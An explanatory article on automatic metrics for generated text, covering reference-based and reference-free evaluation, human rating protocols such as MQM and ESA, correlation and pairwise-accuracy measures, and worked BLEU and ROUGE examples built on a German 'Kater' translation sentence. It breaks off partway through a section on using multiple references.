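# Reference-based and reference-free metrics for evaluating generated text

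## What a reference stands for, and how a metric is checked against people

Natural language generation is the production of text by computer programs. It includes machine translation, summarization, question answering, conversation, image captioning and story writing. The method developers trust most for judging the output is to have other people read and rate it. Because that is slow and expensive, they mostly use automatic metrics, which take a generated text and return a number that should be close to the rating a person would have given.

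Three texts can enter into the calculation. The source is the input that the system received, such as a sentence to translate, an article to summarise or the conversation so far. The candidate is the text that the system generated and that the metric scores. A reference is a text, usually by a human writer, that serves as an example of a good output for the same source. A reference-based metric needs at least one reference. A reference-free metric works from the source and the candidate alone; in translation, researchers also call this quality estimation. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, write the two as functions:

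M(source, candidate, reference) → a number

M(source, candidate) → a number

Many reference-based metrics ignore the source and only compare the candidate with the reference. Whether or not they use the source, all reference-based metrics use a worked answer that the system didn't have when it generated the candidate. A reference-free metric has to score the candidate using only the material that the system had.

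Most evaluation studies so far have used references, according to Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki's (2025) survey, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. They explain that people look for alternatives because somebody has to write and check the references, and because for some tasks, especially dialogue, it is not obvious what to write.

### One sample from the acceptable outputs

Nearly every source has a set of acceptable outputs, and the reference is a single sample from that set. For the question "In which year did the Berlin Wall fall?", the set contains "1989" and a few longer ways to say so, and one reference covers it well. For translation, the set is already "large and usually unknown", according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021).

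Human responses vary even more when the source leaves the content open. *What Comes Next?* (2023) estimated how much people differ when several of them respond to the same input, and found dialogue to be the most open-ended of the tasks on every linguistic level. Perhaps surprisingly, stories from a collection of writing prompts varied less than dialogue replies. Still, two writers are unlikely to turn the same premise into the same story, so a single reference gives very little information about what else would be acceptable.

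A German example shows what this means for a metric. The source is "Doch er ist nicht krank, er hat nur einen mächtigen Kater", and the reference is "But he is not ill, he only has quite a hangover". *Kater* can mean a hangover or a cat. Deutsch and colleagues searched for a translation that one reference-free metric scores highly, and they got a wrong one: "But he is not sick, he has only one powerful cat". A correct but looser translation would be "He isn't sick, though, just badly hung over".

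The wrong candidate matches the reference's wording for most of the sentence but goes wrong at the end, in the words that carry the meaning. The correct paraphrase shares almost no words with the reference. Ito and colleagues call similarity to a reference a proxy for quality, but here, measuring similarity by wording would rate the bad translation too high and the good one too low.

A reference-free metric does not depend on which acceptable output somebody happened to write down, but it needs more knowledge of its own. It has to infer from the source that *Kater* means a hangover in this sentence, whereas a reference-based metric can use the answer given in the reference. Most of the dispute between the two approaches is about this trade-off, since a reference contains both information about the right answer and one person's incidental choices of phrasing.

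### How people give their ratings

Researchers test whether a metric makes that trade well by measuring how closely its scores agree with human judgements. The result depends heavily on how they collect those judgements.

The simplest way to collect human judgements is with a rating scale. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, began in 2006 with five-point scales for adequacy (does the translation keep the meaning?) and fluency (does it read well?). From 2008 to 2016, its official method was to have raters rank competing translations of the same sentence. With two candidates, ranking becomes a pairwise choice, which many later studies of language models also use. Choosing is easier than grading, but it doesn't show whether the winner was good or just less bad. In 2017 WMT switched to direct assessment, in which raters score a translation by moving a slider between 0 and 100.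 The organisers standardise each rater's scores because some people grade more strictly than others.

Many studies of summarisation metrics use one data set, SummEval. For *SummEval*, Fabbri and Kryściński (2020) collected judgements from experts and crowd workers on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries came from 16 summarisation models. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that three annotators marked each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency here means that the summary states nothing the article does not support. A summary can do well on one dimension and badly on another, so a metric's agreement with people is different for each dimension, and any single figure for "agreement on SummEval" needs a label showing which dimension it refers to.

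Experts and crowd workers are not interchangeable as raters. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared different annotators' relevance rankings of the models and found that experts agreed with one another much more than crowd workers did.

Translation researchers have moved towards having annotators mark errors and calculating a score from them. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each stretch of text that contains an error and gives the error a category (such as accuracy, fluency or terminology) and a severity. A formula then turns the marks into a score. In the version of Freitag and colleagues, a major error adds 5 points, a minor error 1 point, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A segment (one unit of the test set, typically a sentence or a paragraph) that is too garbled to analyse scores 25. Raters mark at most five errors per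 segment, so segment scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 25.

Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors after trying weights from 1 to 10, because it best combined a stable ranking of systems with the ability to tell them apart. Under this scheme, "one powerful cat" would presumably count as a major mistranslation and receive a 5-point penalty. The paraphrase would receive no penalty, or 1 point if a rater found it too casual.

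MQM requires many judgements from trained professionals. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing the full ranking of systems with a Kendall correlation of 0.9 would take 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise. Annotators mark the errors and their severity but not their type, then score the translation from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that this took 32% less time than MQM, with higher agreement both between annotators and within the same annotator's work. Scores computed from the marked errors alone did worse than the annotators' own final scores, so the marking seems to help mostly by making people look closely before they grade. ESA has since become the standard protocol at WMT. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman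 and colleagues, 2025) used ESA ratings for 14 of 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. Guidance on the scoring slider described 0 as broken, 33 as flawed, 66 as good and 100 as perfect.

### Agreement on systems and agreement on segments

Suppose two translation systems, A and B, each translate the same four segments. People rate all eight translations from 0 to 100, and a metric scores them too.

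| Segment | People, A | People, B | Metric, A | Metric, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Average | 75 | 70 | 55 | 50 |

On average people prefer A, by 75 to 70. The metric also puts A ahead, by 55 to 50. At system level, where the only issue is which system is better overall, the metric is right. Segment by segment it is wrong every time: people prefer A on segments 1 and 3 and B on segments 2 and 4, and the metric has each of these the other way round. Its errors cancel in the average. (That its scores run 20 points lower than people's does no harm, because only the comparison between candidates counts.)

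Which level matters depends on the use. A developer choosing between two versions of a system can use a metric that errs on single sentences, provided the errors do not favour one version. Someone picking the best of several candidates for one source, or catching bad translations before a customer reads them, needs agreement at segment level. The best metric can also differ by level. In the 2025 round of WMT, Lavie and colleagues found that prompted language models were strong at system level, while older reference-based metrics did best at segment level.

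Segment-level evaluation also requires choosing which candidates to compare. Pooling the translations of all sources rewards a metric for giving low scores to translations of difficult sources, which it could do without using the translations at all. WMT therefore groups by item, comparing only candidates for the same source and averaging the results over sources. In the table, grouping by item gives four comparisons, and the metric gets none of them right.

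### Correlation, pairwise accuracy and ties

Pearson's r is the most familiar measure of agreement. It is the covariance of the two lists of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 to 1. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Pooling the eight pairs of scores in the table gives an r of −0.6.

Kendall's τ (tau) ignores the size of differences between scores. It uses every possible pair of items, counting the pairs that people and the metric put in the same order (C, for concordant) and those they put in opposite orders (D, for discordant). Without ties, τ = (C − D) / (C + D). Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order, C / (C + D). The two carry the same information, since τ is twice the accuracy minus 1. An accuracy of 0.80 is a τ of 0.60, and tossing a coin gives an accuracy of 0.50 and a τ of 0. This difference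 in scale matters when comparing a paper that reports accuracies with one that reports correlations.

A metric can do well on one measure and poorly on another. If its scores always rise with quality, but along a curve, Kendall's τ is perfect and Pearson's r is not. If they follow a straight line with a lot of noise, Pearson's r is the higher of the two. WMT has changed its system-level measure from Spearman's rank correlation (Pearson's r computed on ranks) to Pearson's r in 2014, then to pairwise accuracy in 2021 and soft pairwise accuracy in 2024.

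Validation methods vary even more outside translation. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates how well-known metrics were first validated and finds that the tasks, data sets, levels of evaluation and correlation measures differed. Two published correlations of 0.8 may therefore be barely comparable.

#### Soft pairwise accuracy

Plain pairwise accuracy treats a hair's breadth and a landslide alike. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, proposed to mend this, asks whether the metric is as certain as people are. Certainty here means a p-value from a permutation test. For each segment one decides at random whether to swap the scores of the two systems, then recomputes the difference between their averages, and repeats this many times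 (Thompson and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions). The p-value is the share of repetitions in which system A leads by at least as much as it really did. Near 0 it means that A is clearly better, near 1 that B is clearly better, and around 0.5 that the scores cannot separate them. Then

SPA = the average, over all pairs of systems, of 1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

If the human ratings give a p-value of 0.04 for a pair of systems and the metric's scores give 0.30, the pair contributes 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. Under pairwise accuracy it would contribute 1, because both rank the same system higher. If the human ratings show no difference (p = 0.5) and the metric's scores show a nearly certain one (p = 0.01), the pair contributes 0.51, whichever system the metric ranks higher.

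In the table with four segments, there are 16 ways to swap the scores, and A leads by 5 points or more in 6 of them. This is true of both the human ratings and the metric's scores, so both p-values are 0.375 and SPA is 1, the maximum. A metric can therefore give the same result as human ratings on which system is better and how uncertain that is, even if it orders no single pair of translations correctly.

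SPA separates metrics more finely than pairwise accuracy does. The English–German test of 2022 had 14 systems, which form 91 pairs, and pairwise accuracy gave the 21 metrics only 11 distinct values, with one five-way tie. SPA gave each metric a different value, and the number of statistically significant differences between metrics rose from 108 to 163. Thompson and colleagues left reference-free metrics out of these experiments, though the formula does not require a reference. They acknowledge as a weakness that SPA treats a system's score as the mean of its segment scores. Some metrics compute the system score differently, including BLEU, the best-known count of words and phrases shared with a reference.

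#### Ties at segment level

Two systems rarely get exactly the same average score, but two individual translations often get the same rating, particularly when neither contains an error. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that 53% of the pairs in the English–German MQM ratings it examined were ties, and that 40% of all pairs consisted of two error-free translations. Trained metrics that output a decimal number almost never produce a tie, but a language model that grades in round numbers often does. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, tied on 70% of pairs.

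Older versions of Kendall's τ handle ties badly. Suppose people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, including ties. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which gets only 9 right because it gives different scores to the four equal translations. The variant of τ that WMT used in seven of the years between 2010 and 2020 skips every pair that people scored equally, so the second metric gets a perfect 1.0 and the first, which is better, gets 0.78.

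Deutsch, Foster and Freitag replace τ with an accuracy that counts a metric's tie as correct when people also tie, which gives 0.93 and 0.60 here. To be fair to metrics that never tie, they add tie calibration, which treats two scores as equal if they differ by less than a threshold. They choose the threshold for each metric that maximizes its accuracy. WMT now reports the result, tie-calibrated segment accuracy, at segment level.

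The choice of statistic can greatly change a metric's rank. Among 18 entries for English–German in 2022, GEMBA-GPT-4, which uses a language model to judge translations, came first under one version of τ, fifteenth under another and sixth under tie-calibrated accuracy, all computed from the same scores.

Tie-calibrated accuracy can mislead because its floor is not zero. A dummy metric that declared every pair equal scored 0.534 on that data and the best real metric scored 0.605, with all the other entries falling between them. The tie threshold also comes from the same test set used to evaluate the metric, so it may not carry over to other data. For Chinese–English, the best threshold from 2021 suited the 2022 data poorly, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

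### When a high or low correlation misleads

Even a well-chosen measure can mislead when the data are flawed. A few very bad systems are enough to inflate Pearson's r. Any reasonable metric gives them far lower scores than the other systems, so the correlation is high even if the metric agrees poorly with people on the rest. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) recomputed the 2019 WMT results after removing systems whose human scores lay unusually far from the median. For English–German, this removed two of the 22 systems.

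| English–German, WMT 2019 | Pearson's r, all 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap with the reference) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-1 (embeddings, compared with the reference) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 (embeddings, compared with the source) | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-1 and YiSi-2 both use embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents words or sentences, and they differ only in the text with which they compare the candidate. With all systems included, the reference-free YiSi-2 looks slightly weaker than the reference-based YiSi-1. Without the two outliers, YiSi-2 has no relation to human judgement, so the agreement with people depended entirely on the reference. For English–Russian, an outlier instead made YiSi-2 look worse. YiSi-2 had scored one poor system highly, which gave it a correlation with human judgement (r) of −0.77, and without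 that system r was 0.13.

Pearson's r is unstable on small samples, so computing it on only the best few systems doesn't avoid the problem of outliers. For German–English, the r between BLEU and human judgments was 1 on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four. Measures based on rank order are less affected by outliers, and in SPA an outlier's influence stops growing once its p-value is close to 0 or 1.

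The raters are another source of error. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-evaluate outputs from the 2020 WMT test using MQM, with three translators per segment. The original ratings came from crowd workers for Chinese–English and from a mixture of researchers and translators for English–German. At system level, the old and new scores correlated weakly for English–German and negatively for Chinese–English. One human translation into English ranked last of nine in the original ratings but second of ten with MQM, ahead of every machine translation.

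Linguists produced one of the ten German translations by paraphrasing an existing reference as heavily as they could, changing both its vocabulary and its sentence structures. The WMT raters ranked it last, but the professionals ranked it third, behind two other human translations and ahead of all seven machine systems. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers favour literal translations that are easy to check. If so, less expert raters can make the same mistake as a metric that counts matching words, and penalise an acceptable output because it differs greatly from the obvious one.

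For English–German, the metrics' average system-level τ was 0.44 against the original WMT ratings and 0.64 against the professionals' MQM ratings, and almost every metric agreed with the professionals better than the WMT raters did. Part of the metrics' apparent failure was therefore noise in the original ratings. But the MQM ratings also revealed a weakness in the metrics. When human translations were included in the comparison, the average τ against MQM fell to 0.12, because the metrics' scores did not reflect how much better those translations were.

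Professional ratings are also an imperfect standard. When a separate group of professionals graded the same translations on a scale from 0 to 6, their ranking of systems mostly matched the MQM ranking, but on single segments τ between the two sets of ratings was only about 0.5. It would be odd to expect much higher segment-level agreement from a metric.

To avoid hiring bilinguals, organisers have often asked raters to compare the candidate translation with a reference in their own language. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference bias in monolingual machine translation evaluation*, concluded that this leaves annotators "strongly biased" by the reference. Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) re-examined the question in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, and the strength of the effect should not be treated as settled. The 2020 Chinese–English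 ratings, which agreed so badly with MQM, do not settle it either, because the raters both worked from a reference and were crowd workers, and the data cannot separate these two possible causes.

If raters mark a candidate down because it departs from the reference, a reference-based metric that does the same will agree with them, and the agreement will look like accuracy. Ratings from people who read the source, as in MQM, do not give reference-based metrics this advantage over reference-free ones.

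## Counting shared words with one reference: BLEU and ROUGE

The simplest way to compare a candidate with a reference is to count the words that occur in both. BLEU does this for translations and ROUGE for summaries, and researchers still report both more than twenty years after their release. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For example, "he" is a unigram, "he is" is a bigram, and "he is not" is a trigram. Precision is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number in the candidate, so it measures how much of the candidate also occurs in the reference. Recall is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number in the reference, so it measures how much of the reference the candidate reproduces.

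### BLEU

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 for developers who make frequent small changes to a translation system and cannot wait for human raters to judge each one. In a short account of the metric, Papineni (2002) states the premise that the closer a machine translation is to professional ones, the better it is. He also writes that there is "no single gold standard" for comparison. BLEU accepts several references, but many test sets supply only one.

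The hangover sentence is short enough to score by hand. In lower case and without punctuation, the reference is "but he is not ill he only has quite a hangover" and the wrong candidate is "but he is not sick he has only one powerful cat". Each has 11 words. BLEU starts by computing n-gram precision for each n from 1 to 4.

| n | n-grams in the candidate | Also in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
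| 1 | 11 | 7 (but, he, is, not, he, has, only) | 7/11 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 (but he, he is, is not) | 3/10 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 (but he is, he is not) | 2/9 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 (but he is not) | 1/8 |

Papineni takes the single words as a measure of adequacy and the longer runs as a measure of fluency.

Under a rule called clipping, a word counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The reference contains "he" twice, so a translation consisting of "he" eleven times has a unigram precision of 2/11. Without clipping, its precision would be 11/11.

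BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product:

(7/11 × 3/10 × 2/9 × 1/8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.27

Precision alone would reward a system for writing very little. The fragment "but he is not" is useless as a translation, but every n-gram in it occurs in the reference, so its four precisions are all 1. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference,

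BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For the four-word fragment the penalty is e^(1 − 11/4), which brings the score down from 1 to 0.17. The cat translation is exactly as long as the reference, so it loses nothing and its BLEU is 0.27. (Many papers multiply by 100 and would print 27.)

The correct paraphrase, "he isn't sick though just badly hung over", shares only the word "he" with the reference, so its unigram precision is 1/8 and its other three precisions are 0. BLEU multiplies the four precisions, so a single zero gives the paraphrase a score of 0, while the sentence with the cat gets 0.27. Software for single sentences often replaces the zeros with small positive numbers, a practice called smoothing, but the paraphrase would still score much lower.

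BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets. The program adds up the matches over all segments and the n-grams in all candidates, then divides the first total by the second, so one segment without a shared four-word run cannot reduce the overall score to zero. For a test set of just the cat translation and the paraphrase, the precisions would be 8/19, 3/17, 2/15 and 1/13, the brevity penalty would be e^(1 − 22/19), and BLEU would be about 0.14.

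### ROUGE and chrF

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, adapted the idea to summaries. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, and the basic version, ROUGE-N, is a recall:

ROUGE-N = n-grams of the reference that the candidate also contains / all n-grams of the reference

On the hangover sentence, the wrong candidate scores 7/11 on ROUGE-1 and 3/10 on ROUGE-2, while the correct paraphrase scores 1/11 and 0.

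ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall R is the length of the LCS divided by the length of the reference, and precision P is the same length divided by the length of the candidate. ROUGE-L combines the two:

F = (1 + β²) × R × P / (R + β² × P)

With β = 1, this is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, usually written F1. A larger β gives recall more weight. At the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), the summarisation evaluation campaign whose data Lin used, β was so large that only recall counted.

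Lin explains the need for ROUGE-L using the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, "the gunman", so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score, even though the police are the victims in the second. ROUGE-L gives the first 3/4 and the second 2/4. One weakness of ROUGE-L is that it also gives 2/4 to "the gunman police killed", because the longest common subsequence can include either "the gunman" or "police killed" but not both. Another variant, ROUGE-S, counts all word pairs that appear in the same order in both texts, however far apart, and scores this last candidate between the other two.

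BLEU measures precision and ROUGE measures recall, both for good reasons. A translation should express everything the source expresses and nothing more, so its length should vary little, and words that appear in no reference may be errors. Recall is also hard to define with several references. If one translator wrote "carry" and another wrote "take", a candidate that used both verbs would cover more of the references but be a worse translation.

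A summary leaves out most of the article, and the reader mainly wants to know whether it kept the important points. DUC's judges estimated how much of a human summary's content each candidate covered, which is a human version of recall. DUC also set a length for each task, between 10 and 400 words, so a system could not gain much by writing more. Without a limit, a long summary has an unfair advantage in recall, and many papers now report ROUGE as F1.

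The case for using precision to evaluate translation was always open to question. Turian (2003) found that an F-measure on single words was more reliable than BLEU for the systems in a 2002 evaluation.

Maja Popović's chrF, from 2015, counts runs of characters instead of words. Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)* lists the usual settings as runs of up to six characters and β = 2, which favours recall. A variant called chrF++ adds single words and word pairs. Different forms of a word share most of their letters, so "kill" earns partial credit for "killed", where BLEU gives none. With the spaces removed, "hung over" and "hangover" share a run of six letters. Matching characters doesn't help with synonyms that are spelled differently, such as "sick" and "ill". Still, chrF performed surprisingly well against far more elaborate metrics at WMT in 2025.

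### What the counts miss

The hangover candidates differ from the reference in many places, so changing one word at a time makes it easier to see where BLEU and ROUGE go wrong.

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *yet* he is not ill he only has quite a hangover | yes | 0.89 | 10/11 |
| but he is not ill he only has quite a *cat* | no | 0.89 | 10/11 |
| but he is not *sick* he only has quite a hangover | yes | 0.70 | 10/11 |
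| but he is not sick he has only one powerful cat | no | 0.27 | 7/11 |
| he isn't sick though just badly hung over | yes | 0 | 1/11 |

Most obviously, both metrics penalise valid wording that differs from the reference. "Sick" is as good as "ill" here, but both metrics count it as a mismatch because they compare strings rather than meanings. A valid translation that rephrases the whole sentence loses nearly all of its score.

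An error that ruins the meaning can also lower the score very little. Replacing "hangover" with "cat" leaves ten of the eleven words unchanged, so the sentence still scores higher than most real translations.

Every word counts the same, so replacing "but" with "yet" lowers the score exactly as much as replacing "hangover" with "cat". In BLEU, a word's position matters more than its meaning. A change at either end of the sentence breaks one of the eight four-word runs, while "sick", in the middle, breaks four. As a result, the harmless synonym "sick" lowers the score by 0.30, and "cat" lowers it by only 0.11.

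BLEU also constrains word order only loosely. In *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn pointed out that one can cut a candidate wherever two neighbouring words do not match a bigram in the reference, then shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A candidate of k words with b matching bigrams has (k − b)! such arrangements. The cat translation has (11 − 3)!, or 40,320. One of them, "cat powerful one only has he sick but he is not", scores 0.29, slightly more than the original, because the shuffle happens to create another matching bigram, "only has". Some of the translations they examined, from a strong 2005 system, had more than 10⁷³ arrangements, which no human rater would find all equally good.

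Later metrics of the same family fix some of these problems. METEOR also matches word stems and dictionary synonyms, so it would count "sick" as a match. NIST and CIDEr give more weight to more informative n-grams (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*).

Lin's data suggest that weighting matters. In one DUC task, which involved 100-word summaries of multiple documents, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human scores rose from 0.48 to 0.86 when he excluded very common words. But "not" is a very common word, and a metric that ignores it cannot distinguish a statement from its denial.

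### Why the errors often cancel

With faults like these, it may seem odd that anyone found BLEU or ROUGE useful. But developers mostly use them to compare systems over a whole test set, and there the early results were good. Lin computed Pearson's r between the systems' average ROUGE scores and their average human scores, in three years of DUC data. These are his results with one reference and all words included:

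| Task | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One document, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One document, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several documents, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

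ROUGE's weaker correlations on summaries of several documents may partly reflect noisy human scores. Lin notes that judges rated only about 30 to 60 summaries per system in those tasks, against at least 149 in the single-document tasks. The high correlations also call for some caution, because DUC's judges worked from a single human summary and their scores may share ROUGE's bias towards that writer's choices.

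Even so, r near 0.99 is hard to square with a metric that prefers the cat to the hangover, unless most of the errors cancel. They do, under one condition. Whether a system happens to pick the reference's word is partly luck. On one segment system A writes "ill" where the reference has "ill" and B writes "sick", and on the next segment B is the lucky one. The difference between two systems' average scores is then roughly the sum of three things:

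difference in quality + difference in closeness to the reference's style + luck

The effect of luck shrinks as the test set grows. If luck moves the difference by about 0.2 on a single segment, it moves the average over 1,600 segments by about 0.2/√1,600, or 0.005. (BLEU pools counts instead of averaging scores, but the effect is much the same.) The style term does not shrink. If both systems learned from the same data by the same method, it is close to zero and the metric mostly reflects quality. If one system habitually rephrases, that system loses a little on nearly every segment, and a larger test set only makes the wrong result look more certain.

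A 2005 test by the US standards institute NIST shows both cases in one data set. Seven entries translated Arabic into English. Six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same collection of translations, and most were tuned to maximise BLEU. In the seventh, English speakers who knew no Arabic chose among machine translations of each phrase and then edited the result. Human raters ranked this entry first, but its BLEU score was only the sixth highest.

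Callison-Burch and colleagues report the agreement as R², the square of Pearson's r. R² between BLEU and the adequacy ratings was 0.14 for all seven entries and 0.87 for the six similar ones. For fluency, it was 0.002 for all seven and 0.74 for the six. The outlier here was the best entry, unlike the two in the 2019 German data, which were bad systems that any metric could detect. Dropping it would hide the case where BLEU fails.

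One pair of sentences from that test shows how the edited entry lost points. In the reference, Iran announced that its foreign minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference after the King of Jordan accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The edited version uses "will not attend" and "interfering" instead. Raters gave it 5 and 4 for adequacy. A statistical system produced a garbled sentence that doesn't make clear that Kharazi is staying away, and the raters gave it 3 and 2. Yet the garbled sentence matched 27 single words in the references, while the edited version matched 24, and the two matched about the same number of longer word sequences.

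The first test had only seven entries, and the best of them had human help, so Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test with fully automatic systems. They compared Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems that had learned from the proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained one of the statistical systems on 1/64 of the data, so that its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system for fluency and adequacy, and their ratings showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. The test sentences also came from the parliamentary proceedings, so the statistical systems, unlike Systran, had learned the style of the references.

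### Dialogue and modern summaries

Good replies in a conversation can differ in content as well as style, and content is the bigger problem for these metrics. "Sure, what's on?" and "I can't, I'm working late" are both good replies to "Do you want to see a film tonight?", but they share no words and have opposite meanings. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) compared word-overlap metrics with human ratings of replies. They found a very weak correlation for Twitter conversations and none for technical support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. Oliva and colleagues cite the study for the broader point that such metrics fail where a good output can diverge from the reference.

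Summaries lie somewhere between translation and dialogue, and the evidence for using ROUGE on them has become less favourable since 2004. Oliva and colleagues collect studies that favour different versions of ROUGE. In one study of news summaries, ROUGE-4 matched human judgments best and ROUGE-1 worst. ROUGE-3 did well in another study, on scientific articles, and ROUGE-1 did best in a third. Scores from the different versions are also less consistent with one another when the summaries are good.

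*References Matter* (2025) reports that most automatic metrics correlated poorly with coherence ratings and weakly or moderately with relevance ratings in the SummEval data, whose systems date from 2017 to 2019. The higher correlation with relevance is unsurprising, since shared words give some indication of which topics a summary covers but very little of whether its sentences follow from one another.

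*References Matter* also tested how much system rankings depend on which human summary serves as the reference. For articles with several human summaries, the researchers drew one at random for each article, ranked the systems by their scores, and repeated this 100 times. With BLEU and ROUGE, the 100 rankings correlated only very weakly to moderately with one another, and some pairs correlated negatively. Building the test set with a different but equally qualified writer could easily have changed the conclusion about which system was better.

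A low ROUGE score doesn't show that a summary is bad, because human summaries also score low. *References Matter* scored each human summary against the others for the same article, and the average ROUGE-L was 28.5 out of 100 on SummEval, 27.5 on a collection covering 12 genres, and 24.9 on data from DUC 2004.

This became a practical problem when language models began to write summaries from a prompt alone. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people preferred GPT-3's news summaries but reference-based metrics ranked them low. As with Systran, a likely reason is that models trained on a particular news collection learn the style of its reference summaries, while a model given only a prompt does not.

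The references may now be worse than the texts they are used to score. In *References Matter*, three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents from 1 to 5, without knowing which were written by people and which by four language models from around 2024. Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 for coherence, against 4.54 for the human writers. It scored 4.82 against 4.70 for fluency and 4.26 against 4.22 for relevance, and tied with them at 4.48 for consistency. These differences are small, but a metric that rewards similarity to a reference counts every improvement on it as a mismatch. The metrics in the study agreed weakly or not at all with the students' ratings of the models' summaries.

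### Why people still use them

Researchers still use these metrics despite these problems. *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% of summarisation papers at recent language technology conferences. The next most common reference-based metric, which uses embeddings, appeared in 44%.

There are good reasons for this. Counting words takes almost no computing power, works in nearly any language, and gives the same result every time. BLEU also doesn't rely on a model that a company could change. This makes it hard to bias towards a particular model, whereas a language model that acts as a judge may give higher scores to text that resembles its own. BLEU can still favour a type of system, as the 2005 test shows, especially when developers have tuned their systems to maximise their BLEU scores.

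Reproducing a score depends on preparing the text in the same way. With capitals and punctuation left in, the hangover paraphrase no longer shares the word "he" with the reference, because the paraphrase begins with "He", but it does share a comma. Matt Post's 2018 program SacreBLEU applies standard settings, so scores are comparable across papers that use it.

The metrics also work better for some tasks than others. One study that Oliva and colleagues discuss found that word-based metrics identified poor systems fairly well but were poor at separating medium outputs from good ones. Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for following broad changes to a single system, comparing systems of similar design, and, until a better metric came along, tuning a system's settings. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to look for an improvement in something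 that BLEU models badly. Earlier researchers had tried to improve translation by working out which sense of an ambiguous word was meant, which is the difficulty with *Kater*, and had seen no gain in BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues thought this work might deserve a second look, with human ratings.

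## Using more references, and better ones

When one reference covers too few of the acceptable outputs, collecting more usually helps. How much it helps depends partly on the rule for combining the references, but much more on who wrote them and how.

### Rules for combining references

When there are several references, BLEU limits the matches for each n-gram to the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. An n-gram therefore counts as a match if any reference contains it, and a candidate's n-grams can match different references. In the brevity penalty, the reference length r is that of the reference closest in length to the candidate.

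Most other metrics score the candidate against each reference separately and then combine the scores. According to *References Matter*, METEOR and BERTScore (a metric that compares embeddings) usually take the maximum, while ROUGE can take either the maximum or the mean. The maximum depends only on the reference most like the candidate, while the mean depends on how closely the candidate resembles all of them.

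Suppose a second translator renders the hangover sentence as "He is not sick, he is just badly hung over". The correct paraphrase, "he isn't sick though just badly hung over", now has precisions of 6/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5. It has 8 words and the reference closer in length has 10, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/8), or 0.78, and BLEU rises from 0 to 0.30. But the cat sentence now also matches on "sick", "not sick" and "sick he". Its precisions are 8/11, 5/10, 4/9 and 3/8, and its BLEU rises from 0.27 to 0.50.

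| References and rule | Wrong candidate (cat) | Correct paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| First reference only | 0.27 | 0 |
| Second reference only | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Both, mean of the two scores | 0.31 | 0.15 |
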